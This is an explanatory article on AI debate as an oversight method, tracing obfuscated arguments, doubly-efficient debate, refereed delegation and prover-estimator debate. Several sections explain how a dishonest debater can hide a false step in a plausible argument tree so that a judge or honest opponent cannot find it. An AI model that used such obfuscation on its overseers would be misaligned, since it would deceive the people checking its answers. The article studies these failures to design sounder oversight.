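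They also worked out how someone could hide a numerical error. Suppose Alice and Bob can count the items in a small block exactly but can only estimate the number in a larger range. Alice overstates the total for 1,024 blocks by 8. When Bob disputes it, she splits the range in half and gives a figure for each half, using her estimates and dividing the excess evenly. After ten splits, the debate is about a single block, whose share of the excess averages 8/1,024 of an item. If her estimates are good, her number will be wrong for only about eight blocks. Bob has to guess at every split, so he has less than a 1% chance of ending at one of them.

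In August 2020 the team still expected honesty to win. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes wrote that the person with the better answer should win if they understood why it was good and had practised. She asked for volunteers who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, whom she offered $30 an hour. Screened judges would have five minutes to decide the final round.

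By December, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years before. Barnes and Christiano found that, in ordinary language, people could often create the problem deliberately, with an argument that looked honest.

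### Building a false argument

Barnes and Christiano drew the false arguments as trees. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The nodes below it are subquestions whose dishonest answers are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above. In one tree, answering "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to imply that the answer to the main question is "It speeds up". The argument is flawed if the dishonest answers below a node don't imply the one above, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every node.

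Their method for building such a tree is an ordinary-language version of the recipe with 50% likely statements. Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer she has to defend is right, and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would claim, and it should be substantial enough that assuming it would help her a good deal if it is false. As in the recipe, she then claims both the subclaim and the step from it to her answer.

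The 50% leaves Bob with no good choice. He would dispute the subclaim if it were clearly false, and the step from the subclaim to her answer if it were clearly true.

Suppose a ball on a string is circling a pole, and the string winds round the pole and gets shorter. Ignoring friction, the ball keeps the same speed, because the string always pulls at right angles to the direction in which the ball is moving. Alice claims that it speeds up. Bob knows this is false, because a fixed pole can't give the ball any energy, but he has never worked out the forces. Alice makes two claims:

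- The string pulls harder as it gets shorter.
- If the string pulls harder as it gets shorter, the ball must be speeding up.

If the ball were speeding up, the string would certainly pull harder. If it isn't, Bob can't say offhand. In fact the string does pull harder, since it takes a stronger pull to hold a ball to a tighter curve at the same speed. If Bob disputes this, he ends up attacking a true statement. If he disputes the second claim, which is false, Alice supports it with two more:

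- Because the ball is spiralling inwards, the string pulls it slightly forwards.
- A string that pulls harder and slightly forwards makes the ball speed up.

This time the first claim is false and the second is true. The false one is an easy mistake to make, because it would be correct if someone shortened the string by pulling it through a pipe at the centre. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's interactive model *Spinning Mass with Variable Radius* shows the ball speeding up in that case. Wesleyan University's lecture demonstration *1Q40.26 Pulling on the Whirligig* shows both cases, using one cord that wraps round a rod and another that the lecturer pulls through a hole in a table.

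A physicist would find the flaw in these four statements after a few minutes of working by hand. But Alice can make each new claim in one sentence, and Bob may need a calculation to check it. According to Barnes and Christiano, Alice ends up either defending something true or having many false assumptions, from which she can easily defend a false answer.

### How honest arguments compare

Judges could learn to reject obfuscated arguments if honest ones looked different. Barnes and Christiano considered two possible differences, but honest arguments can share both features. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how anyone reached the conclusion, but an honest expert who solved a problem with intuition or shortcuts also has to write a different argument for a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being true, as obfuscated ones do.

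To check this, the researchers began drawing the argument trees that an honest debater would need. For a question called "Switch", the tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the honest argument expanded. The largest disagreement over a leaf, or final statement, was between a probability of about 100% from the honest debater and 96% from the dishonest one. The researchers estimated that a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

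The judge needs to be so confident because of the scoring rule. Suppose the honest debater's "about 100%" means 99.9%. Under logarithmic scoring, he gains about 0.04 points over his opponent if the statement is true and loses about 3.7 if it is false, so he comes out ahead only if the judge is nearly 99% sure that it is true. A careful layperson who is 95% sure of a correct statement about physics would therefore favour the dishonest debater.

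The honest argument about the three icebergs had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Barnes and Christiano expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one node, because whoever wrote it hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes would support it. The debater would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in both air and water. In the first bath, neorich had also overlooked the buoyancy of air.

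### How strong the evidence is

The researchers wrote both the false trees and the honest ones, and also judged how alike they looked. Barnes and Christiano report no figures for how often judges sided with an obfuscated argument or an honest expert failed to find the flaw. The honest trees were also unfinished, and more work might have strengthened the weak node about icebergs.

The physics trees are also limited by their small size. Nobody can read a factoring argument with 2¹⁰²⁴ statements, but an expert can spend an afternoon checking every node of a tree small enough to draw. The physics trees therefore show that an expert may not know which branch to dispute, which is enough to lose a debate that follows one branch. They don't show that the flaw would survive a patient search. To show that, Alice would have to keep the method going over far more rounds without writing anything an expert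 recognises as false.

The method's value was even less clear in free-text debates. Barnes and Christiano give examples of debaters using it there, but note that a dishonest debater already has other ways to win, such as being vague, changing the subject or deliberately misreading the opponent.

Barnes told Filan in a 2021 interview that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. They had written a number of obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed them", and decided that someone could become good at producing them with practice. She didn't think this should necessarily convince other people, but she was pessimistic and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

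Readers of the 2020 post questioned the same weak points. One noticed that in the tree about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater doubted every part equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and whether the problem might be specific to physics. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, and that AI systems might be able to use the strategy even if people aren't naturally very good at it, so it would not be very reassuring if human debaters failed to build such arguments.

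The same reader suggested that the honest debater could open a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. This is the most natural remedy, because an expert may well find such an argument suspicious. But the reply was that the expert's reasons may be hard to defend in a debate if they amount to a physicist's feeling that one approach will be messier than another.

Another exchange concerned iterated amplification, a related proposal by Christiano in which a person answers a hard question by passing subquestions to AI systems, which may pass on subquestions of their own. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument there is a set of subquestions that includes some the system can't answer. The final answer may then be wrong, and people can't always tell it from a good answer without checking every subquestion. If so, the problem can arise even in a procedure that has no opponent.

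One reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that the honest one could quote any passage that lacked support. According to the reply, debate would probably run much like this in practice, but the limit on length that Barnes and Christiano had named in the post would still apply.

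## Writing out the whole argument: doubly-efficient debate

A debater can hide a flaw only in a part of the argument that nobody has written out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a protocol on this idea in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023; ICML 2024). One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument, and the other, Bob, then has to name a wrong step.

The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The judge checks a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem without a debate, and wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

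### The protocol step by step

Alice and Bob start with a question and a program M, a fixed list of instructions that answers the question by outputting 1 or 0. The instructions may be code or ordinary language, and some may ask for a human judgement. Alice claims that the output is 1, and Bob disputes this.

1. Alice writes out a transcript, which gives the result of every step of M.
2. Bob names one step whose result doesn't follow from the earlier results it depends on.
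3. The judge reads that step and the results it depends on, and checks it, asking a person at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

The Fermat test on 8051 is a program of this kind. It has 20 steps, twelve squarings and eight doublings, and the true final remainder is 2274. Suppose Alice claims the final remainder is 1, as it would be if 8051 were prime. Her first 17 lines are correct, and the 17th gives 6881. Line 18 should give the remainder of 6881² divided by 8051, which is 230, but she writes 4026. The last two lines follow correctly from the false one, because twice 4026 leaves a remainder of 1, and 1 squared is 1.

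Bob runs the test himself and compares his list with hers. The lists first differ at line 18, so he names that line. The judge squares 6881, divides by 8051, gets a remainder of 230 and rules for Bob.

Bob can always win by naming the first line where the lists differ. That line depends only on earlier lines, where the lists agree, so Alice's version would match his if she had worked it out correctly. Naming line 20 would not help him, even though it is false, because it follows from line 19.

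Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater always wins if human judgement is deterministic, meaning that the same question always gets the same answer. If M takes T steps, the honest debater's running time is proportional to T log T, slightly more than one run of M. The judge's time is proportional to log T times the length of one question to a person.

### Why Bob can find the error

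In the factoring example, Alice claimed that 8051 had no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Each claim summarised dozens of divisions that nobody had done. Under the new protocol, M might be the instruction to divide 8051 by every number from 2 to 89. Alice has to write 88 remainders. Bob does the same divisions and sees that dividing by 83 leaves a remainder of 0.

For RSA-2048, nobody could write out all those divisions, but an honest Alice can still write out a primality test.

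This removes the symmetry between honest and obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. Bob can find any flaw in a full transcript by running M once. So if he can't name a flawed step, the judge can rule against him without being unfair to an honest Bob.

A checker could also read the whole transcript, but the debate saves most of that reading. This matters most for long documents in which a single passage can do great damage, because a random sample could miss it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. Legislators passed them without realising how much power a few phrases gave him. An opponent who knew the law as well as Moses did could have pointed to those phrases.

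The guarantee depends on debaters predicting human answers accurately, since Bob also has to fill in those answers in his own transcript. If he mispredicts one, he may dispute a correct line or overlook a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this may attribute too much ability to AI systems. They leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough, and what happens if people get some questions wrong.

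### When people disagree

For many questions there is no single human answer to predict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She gives an AI system a plan in ordinary language:

- Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
- Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks.
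- Combine the results with a random-effects model, a method of averaging that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
- Measure what accounts for the differences between the studies.

The plan is the program M. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so the model represents the human answer as the answer of a randomly chosen person. At such a step, Alice now states a probability instead of "yes" or "no", for instance that 3/4 of people would say a certain study has a clear flaw.

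The debate then needs a yes or no, because the later steps depend on whether the study stays in. If Alice drew the answer herself, she could state honest probabilities and still cheat by dropping the borderline studies that found no effect. The debaters therefore draw it together. Each chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol uses separate copies of the debaters so that neither number can depend on the other. They add the numbers and discard the whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.81 add up to 1.43, which leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes" and the study is left out. The result is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so one honest debater is enough to make the draw fair.

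Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks a sample of people the question at that step. If the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the last line of the transcript.

Alice could still try to cheat slightly at every step. In a program of T steps, she could shift each probability by about 1/T, too little for the judge to detect, and the shifts might add up to a large change in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz condition. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ changes the probability that the program outputs 1 by less than Kδ.

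They contrast averages with parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Suppose a program picks one of a thousand people at random and reports that person's answer. If everyone becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to say "yes", the program becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to report "yes", so K is about 1. Now suppose the program instead reports whether the number of people who say "yes" is odd. If all thousand are certain to say "no", the number is zero, which is even. If each has a 0.1% chance of saying "yes", the number is odd 43% of the time, so K is more than 400.

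For a K-Lipschitz program, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. This is low partly because M only has to be right two times in three, and the judge can raise it by repeating the debate. The honest debater's running time grows in proportion to K²T log T. The number of questions to people grows in proportion to K², so longer programs don't need more questions if K stays the same.

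In the published proof, the judge settles a disputed step by collecting 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 answers, which is almost 20 million when K is 1. The judge needs so many because the proof requires a probability that is accurate to about one part in 600. A version of the theorem with somewhat different constants has also been verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The theorem is useful for showing how the required work grows, but not for deciding how many people to ask.

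The condition also excludes some of the conjunctive arguments for which an opponent is most useful. Suppose a contract passes only if a thousand passages each get the approval of one randomly chosen person. If everybody approves of every passage, the contract always passes, but if each passage has a 0.1% chance of being rejected, it passes only 37% of the time. K is therefore more than 600, and K² is far more than the thousand questions it would take to check every passage. Taking the majority view of 101 people on each passage can avoid this. If 90% of people approve of each one, K falls to about 4. The debaters must then predict a hundred times as many answers, but the judge's work no longer depends on the number of passages. Stability, the condition that a later protocol places on arguments, has a similar purpose.

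The Lipschitz condition admits some plans that the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues can't handle. Suppose a plan has a thousand questions but the result depends on only one answer. K is then only 1, so the debate theorem applies, but a judge who checks only a sample of the answers would probably miss the decisive one.

The researcher could also ask the AI system to produce a plan, justify it and carry it out. Alice then has to supply the plan and its justification first, and M becomes the instruction to check that every step of the justification is clearly correct and then execute the plan. With this addition, the theorem covers the problems in MA, with human judgement included, provided that the checking program meets the Lipschitz condition. Barnes and Christiano had named MA as the limit of what debaters with feasible computation could establish, so the protocol reaches that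 limit. The bound on the honest debater's work doesn't include the work of finding the plan.

People are needed only during training, when two copies of a system debate each other and a person rules on the disputed step. In use, the copies still debate, but nobody judges, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### Earlier work on efficient provers

Cryptographers had already studied honest provers with limited power, because people with weak computers wanted to hand work to stronger computers they didn't trust. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* presented an interactive proof in which a single prover convinces a much weaker client that it has carried out a computation correctly. An honest prover needs only polynomial time. The method turns the computation into algebra, as Shamir's does, so it fails when some of the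 steps are human answers.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, gave the same job to several servers. In this scheme, called refereed delegation, the client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. If two servers report different results, the client looks for the point where their computations diverged. It compares them at the halfway point, then halfway through the part still in dispute, and so on.

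Alice and Bob could settle their dispute about 8051 this way. They agree on the starting number and disagree about line 20.

| Line compared | Alice | Bob | The error is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 81 | lines 11 to 20 |
| 15 | 4704 | 4704 | lines 16 to 20 |
| 18 | 4026 | 230 | lines 16 to 18 |
| 17 | 6881 | 6881 | line 18 |

A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 comparisons. In a real program, each line is the entire state of the machine, including its memory, so the servers send short fingerprints of the states, called hashes. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so a server can't later substitute a different state. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a way to build the hash so that a referee can check one step with a constant number of reads and writes, however large the memory is. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin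 for Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers. Their journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also extends the algebraic method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to several servers, for computations that split well into parallel parts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues include a debate of this form for judges who can't look up single lines in a long transcript. Alice states the middle configuration of M's run, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. The judge's time is proportional to S log T, where S is the memory M uses. The best comparable single-prover method takes time that grows with the square of S, is much more complicated, and can't handle human answers.

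Refereed delegation works only if two honest servers get exactly the same result. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies it to training neural networks, where different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so two honest companies could train the same network and end up with slightly different ones. *Verde* uses a software library that fixes the order, which made training and running a small language model about 60% slower. The referee can then narrow a dispute down to one training step and to one operation within it. Rerunning that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Two honest systems in a debate may also predict slightly different human answers, but the judge allows for this by tolerating small errors in probability.

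The approach also works when the truth comes from an experiment. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, when each laboratory test is expensive. She draws a sample of proteins and has two provers report the models' predictions and the true results. If the provers disagree about a value, she checks it herself and accepts the rest from the prover who was right.

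The judge needs only one test, but how much work the provers must do depends on the guarantee she wants. If she wants the chosen model's error to be at most a few percent larger than the better model's, however small that error is, an honest prover may need exponential time. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol can avoid this, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. The judge's work can therefore be tiny even when the honest prover's work is infeasible.

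### When the transcript is too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write out the argument in steps that a person could judge, and this version may be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Irving discuss how much longer in a 2024 post. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard computer can carry out any feasible computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so in principle the human version is only polynomially longer. But a polynomial can be n¹⁰⁰, and an argument of that length would be impossible to write out even for n = 10. A system might have learned a quick, reliable rule from its training data, while a justification that people could check would be about as long as the data itself.

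To model this, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle, D, which gives the AI system's own quick judgements. The first oracle, H, still gives human answers. Both can now answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. They also assume that each of D's answers can be broken down into smaller steps that people can judge, and that the number of steps depends on the length of the question.

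Alice can now write a short argument in terms of D's judgements and expand only the line Bob disputes into human steps. The post also describes a version with a series of oracles, each of which, given more steps, can answer whatever the next one up can. With k levels and t steps at each level, Alice writes about k × t lines instead of tᵏ. With four levels of a thousand steps each, that is 4,000 lines instead of a trillion.

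The problem of obfuscated arguments recurs here because Alice can write "yes" or "no" on lines where D's answer is "I don't know". In the original protocol, Bob found the false line by running M and comparing the results. If he does that now, he may get "I don't know" on every line. He then has to expand every line to find the false one, which in the four-level example means writing a trillion lines.

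The judge can consult only H, and so can't settle this by asking whether Alice really knew the answers. Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed exposing her by planting questions with hidden answers.

The factoring argument is a special case of this model, with each range of numbers as one question to D. In the model's terms, the full transcript worked because it contained only questions that both debaters could answer. The 2024 conference slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues list obfuscated arguments as future work. The paper calls for an intermediate model in which the honest debater always has an efficient strategy but nobody has to write out an argument that people could check in full.

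## Asking for probabilities: prover-estimator debate

An honest Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules of recursive debate require him to pick out the false part, and he knows only that some part is false. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which lets Bob use what he knows by giving each part a probability. The July 2026 version of the paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, adds Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun as authors and corrects an error in the main theorem.

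Alice, the prover, still splits claims into subclaims, but she now also chooses which subclaim to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. Nobody has to write out the whole argument, whereas Alice must do so in doubly-efficient debate.

### The rules, round by round

Everyone first agrees on a rule for how the answers to the subclaims settle a claim. The rule might be that a claim is true if all its subclaims are true, or if most of them are.

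Alice then answers the question with "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets one point if it matches her answer. If she says "yes" and Bob says 80%, she gets 0.8 points on average. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
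2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob states the probability that each subclaim is true. He may make it depend on the answers to the subclaims before it.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives every subclaim an answer, and the agreed rule turns these into an answer to the claim.
5. Alice wins points if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
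6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, with the probability Bob has just given it.

The fifth step tests Bob's consistency. Suppose he gave a claim a 70% chance of being true, and Alice said this was too high. She splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true for it to hold. Bob gives the first an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first is true. These numbers imply a 40% chance for the claim, so on average Alice wins 0.3 times the stake for that round. If she had said "about right", neither side would have won anything.

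After an agreed number of splits, a person says whether the remaining claim is true. Alice wins the difference between this verdict and Bob's probability if she predicted its direction and loses it otherwise, and Bob loses whatever she wins.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ (rho) each round. If the opening draw is worth one point, the first consistency test is worth ρ points, the next ρ², and so on until the human check.

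### Ten subclaims and one hidden falsehood

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/10 chance of being false.

Bob's ten probabilities also have to be consistent with his certainty that the main claim is false. If he gave each subclaim an independent 1/10 chance of being false, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were true, and Alice would win points for the inconsistency. He avoids this by making his probabilities conditional. He gives the first subclaim a 1/10 chance of being false, the second a 1/9 chance if the first is true, and so on, until the tenth is certain to be false if the first nine are true. The draw then always contains exactly one false subclaim.

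Alice now picks a subclaim. In nine cases out of ten it is true, so Bob's number is off by 1/10. She splits it into ten more subclaims. Bob spreads his 1/10 chance evenly over them, which gives each a 1/100 chance of being false. His numbers are consistent again, and if all ten are true, each number is off by only 1/100.

Suppose Alice says that Bob's probability for one of these subclaims is too low. If a person checks the subclaim and finds it true, she wins 1/100 of the stake. But in one debate out of a hundred she will have unknowingly picked the false subclaim, and she then loses 99/100 of the stake. Over a hundred such debates, her gains and losses cancel exactly. Raising the stakes doesn't help her, because it multiplies both equally.

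The same method works against the false claim that 8051 is prime. Without looking for the factors, Bob gives each half of the range a 50% chance of containing one, each quarter 25%, and each of the 128 smallest ranges less than 1%. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a more ordinary example, a code change that would put all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer may be sure that the function is full of bugs without being able to point to one, and its programmer may not know where they are either.

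This defence fails if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. She can then pick the false subclaim herself, say that Bob's 90% is too high, and win 9/10 of the stake. When a reader of the 2025 post asked about this case, Irving replied that both debaters have the same heuristics in the theory, as two copies of one AI model would. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if they are similar and Bob can inspect her reasoning or her context. He expects this to fail, as he did in 2018, if she is much stronger than Bob.

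### How far a small error can spread

A dishonest Bob can misuse the method that protects an honest one. Suppose Alice truthfully defends a claim that depends on a thousand steps, all of them true. Bob says the claim is certainly false because exactly one step is wrong, and he gives each step a 1/1,000 chance of being that one. His probabilities are consistent, and his estimate for any step a person checks is off by only 1/1,000. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities if the argument were obfuscated.

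The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. The paper calls this property stability. A split is ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable split.

Suppose Alice claims that a drug works because most studies support it. She correctly says that 400 of the 600 studies, or two thirds, are sound and support the drug. Her claim needs at least 301. Bob wants to make her conclusion look as doubtful as possible while changing the probability that each study is sound and supports the drug by at most ε.

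The conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 400 supporting studies are bad. If Bob's numbers give this a probability P, the expected number of bad studies is at least 100P. Each study has at most a probability ε of being bad, so the expected number is also at most 400ε. So P is at most 4ε.

Bob can reach this limit. With probability 4ε, he declares a random 100 of the 400 studies bad, and otherwise he declares them all good. Each study is then bad with probability 4ε × 1/4 = ε, and the conclusion fails with probability 4ε, so ρ is 4.

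A narrower majority is much less stable. In an example by Li and colleagues, 50 of 99 papers support a claim, so one bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority. Bob can say that exactly one of the 50 is bad and that each is equally likely to be the bad one, so ρ is 50. When a claim needs all of its q subclaims, ρ is q for the same reason. The number ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists had already studied.

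Scientists use a similar idea when they combine studies. They often remove one study at a time to see how much the overall result changes, and they distrust a result that depends on a single study.

### Why the stakes grow by ρ

In the drug example, the growing stakes protect an honest Alice. Suppose there is only one split before the human check, so the stakes are 1, 4 and 16 points. Alice truthfully says that the drug works, and Bob gives her claim only a 60% chance. Because of Bob's lie, she loses 0.4 points on average in the opening draw.

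Alice then says that 60% is too low. If Bob gives honest probabilities for the studies, they imply that the drug certainly works. His earlier number was 0.4 too low, so she wins 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points.

Bob can avoid this loss by giving probabilities that imply a 60% chance, but because ρ is 4, he must then be off by at least 0.1 for at least one study. Alice picks this study and says that Bob's probability is too low, and a person confirms that the study is good. She wins at least 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 points. Bob loses the same amount if he corrects part of his error now and the rest later. He saves 0.4 points by lying and loses at least 1.6, so he does best by telling the truth.

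With more splits, an error can shrink by a factor of at most ρ each round, but the stake grows by the same factor, so Bob can't reduce his loss by postponing it.

### What the 2026 version proves

The completeness guarantee is that an honest Alice averages at least one point whatever Bob does, even if he has unlimited computing power. It requires that her splits be ρ-stable and that she know the right answer to every subclaim that comes up. If either condition fails on a small fraction of questions, the guarantee still holds on the rest.

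For soundness, suppose Alice uses any strategy and answers a share s of the questions correctly. Some Bob can then keep her average score below s + t, where the designers of the debate can make t as small as they want. Alice earns almost nothing on average on the questions she answers wrongly. If she is right on 90% of questions, she averages less than 0.9 + t, while an Alice who is always right and meets the two conditions gets at least one point.

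Bob's strategy is a circuit whose size is at most proportional to

q × 2³𐞥 × n × d² × ρ²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ / t²

Here q is the number of subclaims in each split, d is the number of splits, and n is the length of a claim. Each gate of the circuit may also run Alice's own strategy. The formula doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, so Alice can't increase Bob's work by choosing subclaims that would take centuries to settle.

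The factor of 2 to the power 3q severely limits how many subclaims each split can have. The factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, about 10¹⁸ for twenty, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, as in the 99-paper example. It is so large because Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers, and q subclaims have 2 to the power q combinations.

Reading the whole argument would mean checking about q to the power d statements. By the formula above, each further split multiplies Bob's work by ρ², so the debate saves work only if ρ² is smaller than q and there are many splits. With ρ at 4, each split would need more than 16 subclaims, and the factor in the formula would already be about 2 × 10¹⁵. The theorem shows that the method can work for very long arguments, but it doesn't give a practical size for Bob.

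Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice makes an unstable argument, or one full of subclaims that nobody can answer, a suitable Bob still keeps her from gaining by lying. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. Developers could also check Alice's average score after training. If Bob is playing well, a score near one point means that she is nearly always right.

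### The error in the 2025 theorem

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint contained an error, and the corrected version defines stability differently. The old definition let Bob be off by less than ε about each subclaim, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims, and required the conclusion to change by less than ε/2 as a result. The new definition limits only the overall probability of each subclaim, so Bob may say that many subclaims will fail together.

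The difference is large in the drug example. If each of the 400 supporting studies has at most a 1% chance of being bad, regardless of the others, the chance that 100 of them are bad is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰, so the argument is almost perfectly stable by the old definition. Under the new definition, Bob can say there is a 4% chance that a random hundred are bad, which still gives each study a 1% chance of being bad.

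The new ρ is at least 1 whenever some set of wrong answers could overturn the conclusion, because Bob can give the whole set a probability ε of failing together. No such split can meet the old requirement of one half. The corrected theorem therefore allows errors to grow between a subclaim and the claim above it, and makes the stakes grow fast enough to compensate.

The corrected proof also changes the guarantees. In the 2025 theorem, an honest Alice's reward was close to 1/n of the final stake, and Bob's circuit had a factor of 2^(2q). In the corrected proof, her reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), which becomes very small when the argument is fragile or has many splits, and the factor in Bob's circuit is 2^(3q).

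### A good Bob that nobody can compute

With the ten subclaims, it was obvious which probabilities Bob should give. In general, he may have partial knowledge about many subclaims, and the soundness proof has to show that suitable probabilities exist.

The proof uses computational indistinguishability. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if every test that Alice can run gives nearly the same average result on true answers as on answers drawn at random from his probabilities. A test takes the question, a set of answers and Bob's probabilities, and produces a number between −1 and 1. Alice is then like a gambler whose bookmaker knows everything she knows. The bookmaker can't predict who will win each race, but she can't profit from his odds in the long run.

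The construction of these probabilities starts by giving every combination of answers the same chance. Each step finds a test that Alice could use to tell the difference and adjusts the probabilities to make that test less effective, until no test works. This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method of improving a guess by small corrections. A known theorem limits how many corrections it needs, and a circuit containing all of them is small enough to serve as Bob's strategy.

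However, nobody can carry out this procedure, because every correction compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which take exponential time to compute, according to the paper. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but doesn't give a feasible way to find him. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training, in which Bob learns from the points he wins and loses, leads to a strategy that is about as good.

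Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such debaters on questions about long reading passages, using small language models with one to eight billion parameters. Bob's estimates didn't improve steadily, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% throughout. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the protocol. They used few splits and did not test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment is better evidence about how hard small models are to train than about whether the protocol solves the problem of obfuscated arguments.

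### Averages, and committing first

The soundness guarantee is that Alice can't get a higher average score over many questions than she would by answering correctly. On a particular question, Bob may be badly wrong and a lying Alice may win. The score is only correlated with the truth, so the judge can't infer the truth from the result of one debate.

The guarantee also depends on the order in which the debaters choose their strategies. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other chooses the best reply to it. The leader picks the strategy that does best when the other player replies this way. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to always playing rock will always lose to paper, so the best commitment is to play each move with probability one third.

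Alice is the leader in prover-estimator debate, meaning that she commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. For each way she might lie, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining by it, but that strategy may do badly if she lies differently. Li and colleagues call this a much weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the other player does, and they expect it to make training less stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that his strategy stays close to the best reply to hers.

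According to the paper, Alice is wrong on less than 5% of questions at such an equilibrium if stability and her knowledge of the subclaims each fail on at most 1% of questions, and she and Bob play almost optimally.

None of this helps if people make predictable mistakes at the final check. Charlie Steiner raised this problem in the comments on the 2025 post, giving the example of a judge who tends to believe claims with a positive tone and disbelieve claims with a negative one. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose their tone. If Bob predicts the judge's biased verdicts, his probabilities for the subclaims may contradict his probability for the claim above them, and Alice wins points for that. If he keeps his probabilities consistent, he loses at the human check.

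Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He sees debate as a faster way to get the result that people would reach if they judged every part of an argument. If their bias makes that result wrong, a debate that reproduces it will be wrong too. He noted that some organisations plan to use such methods to oversee automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

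### Whether the protocol solves the original problem

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims recursively. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

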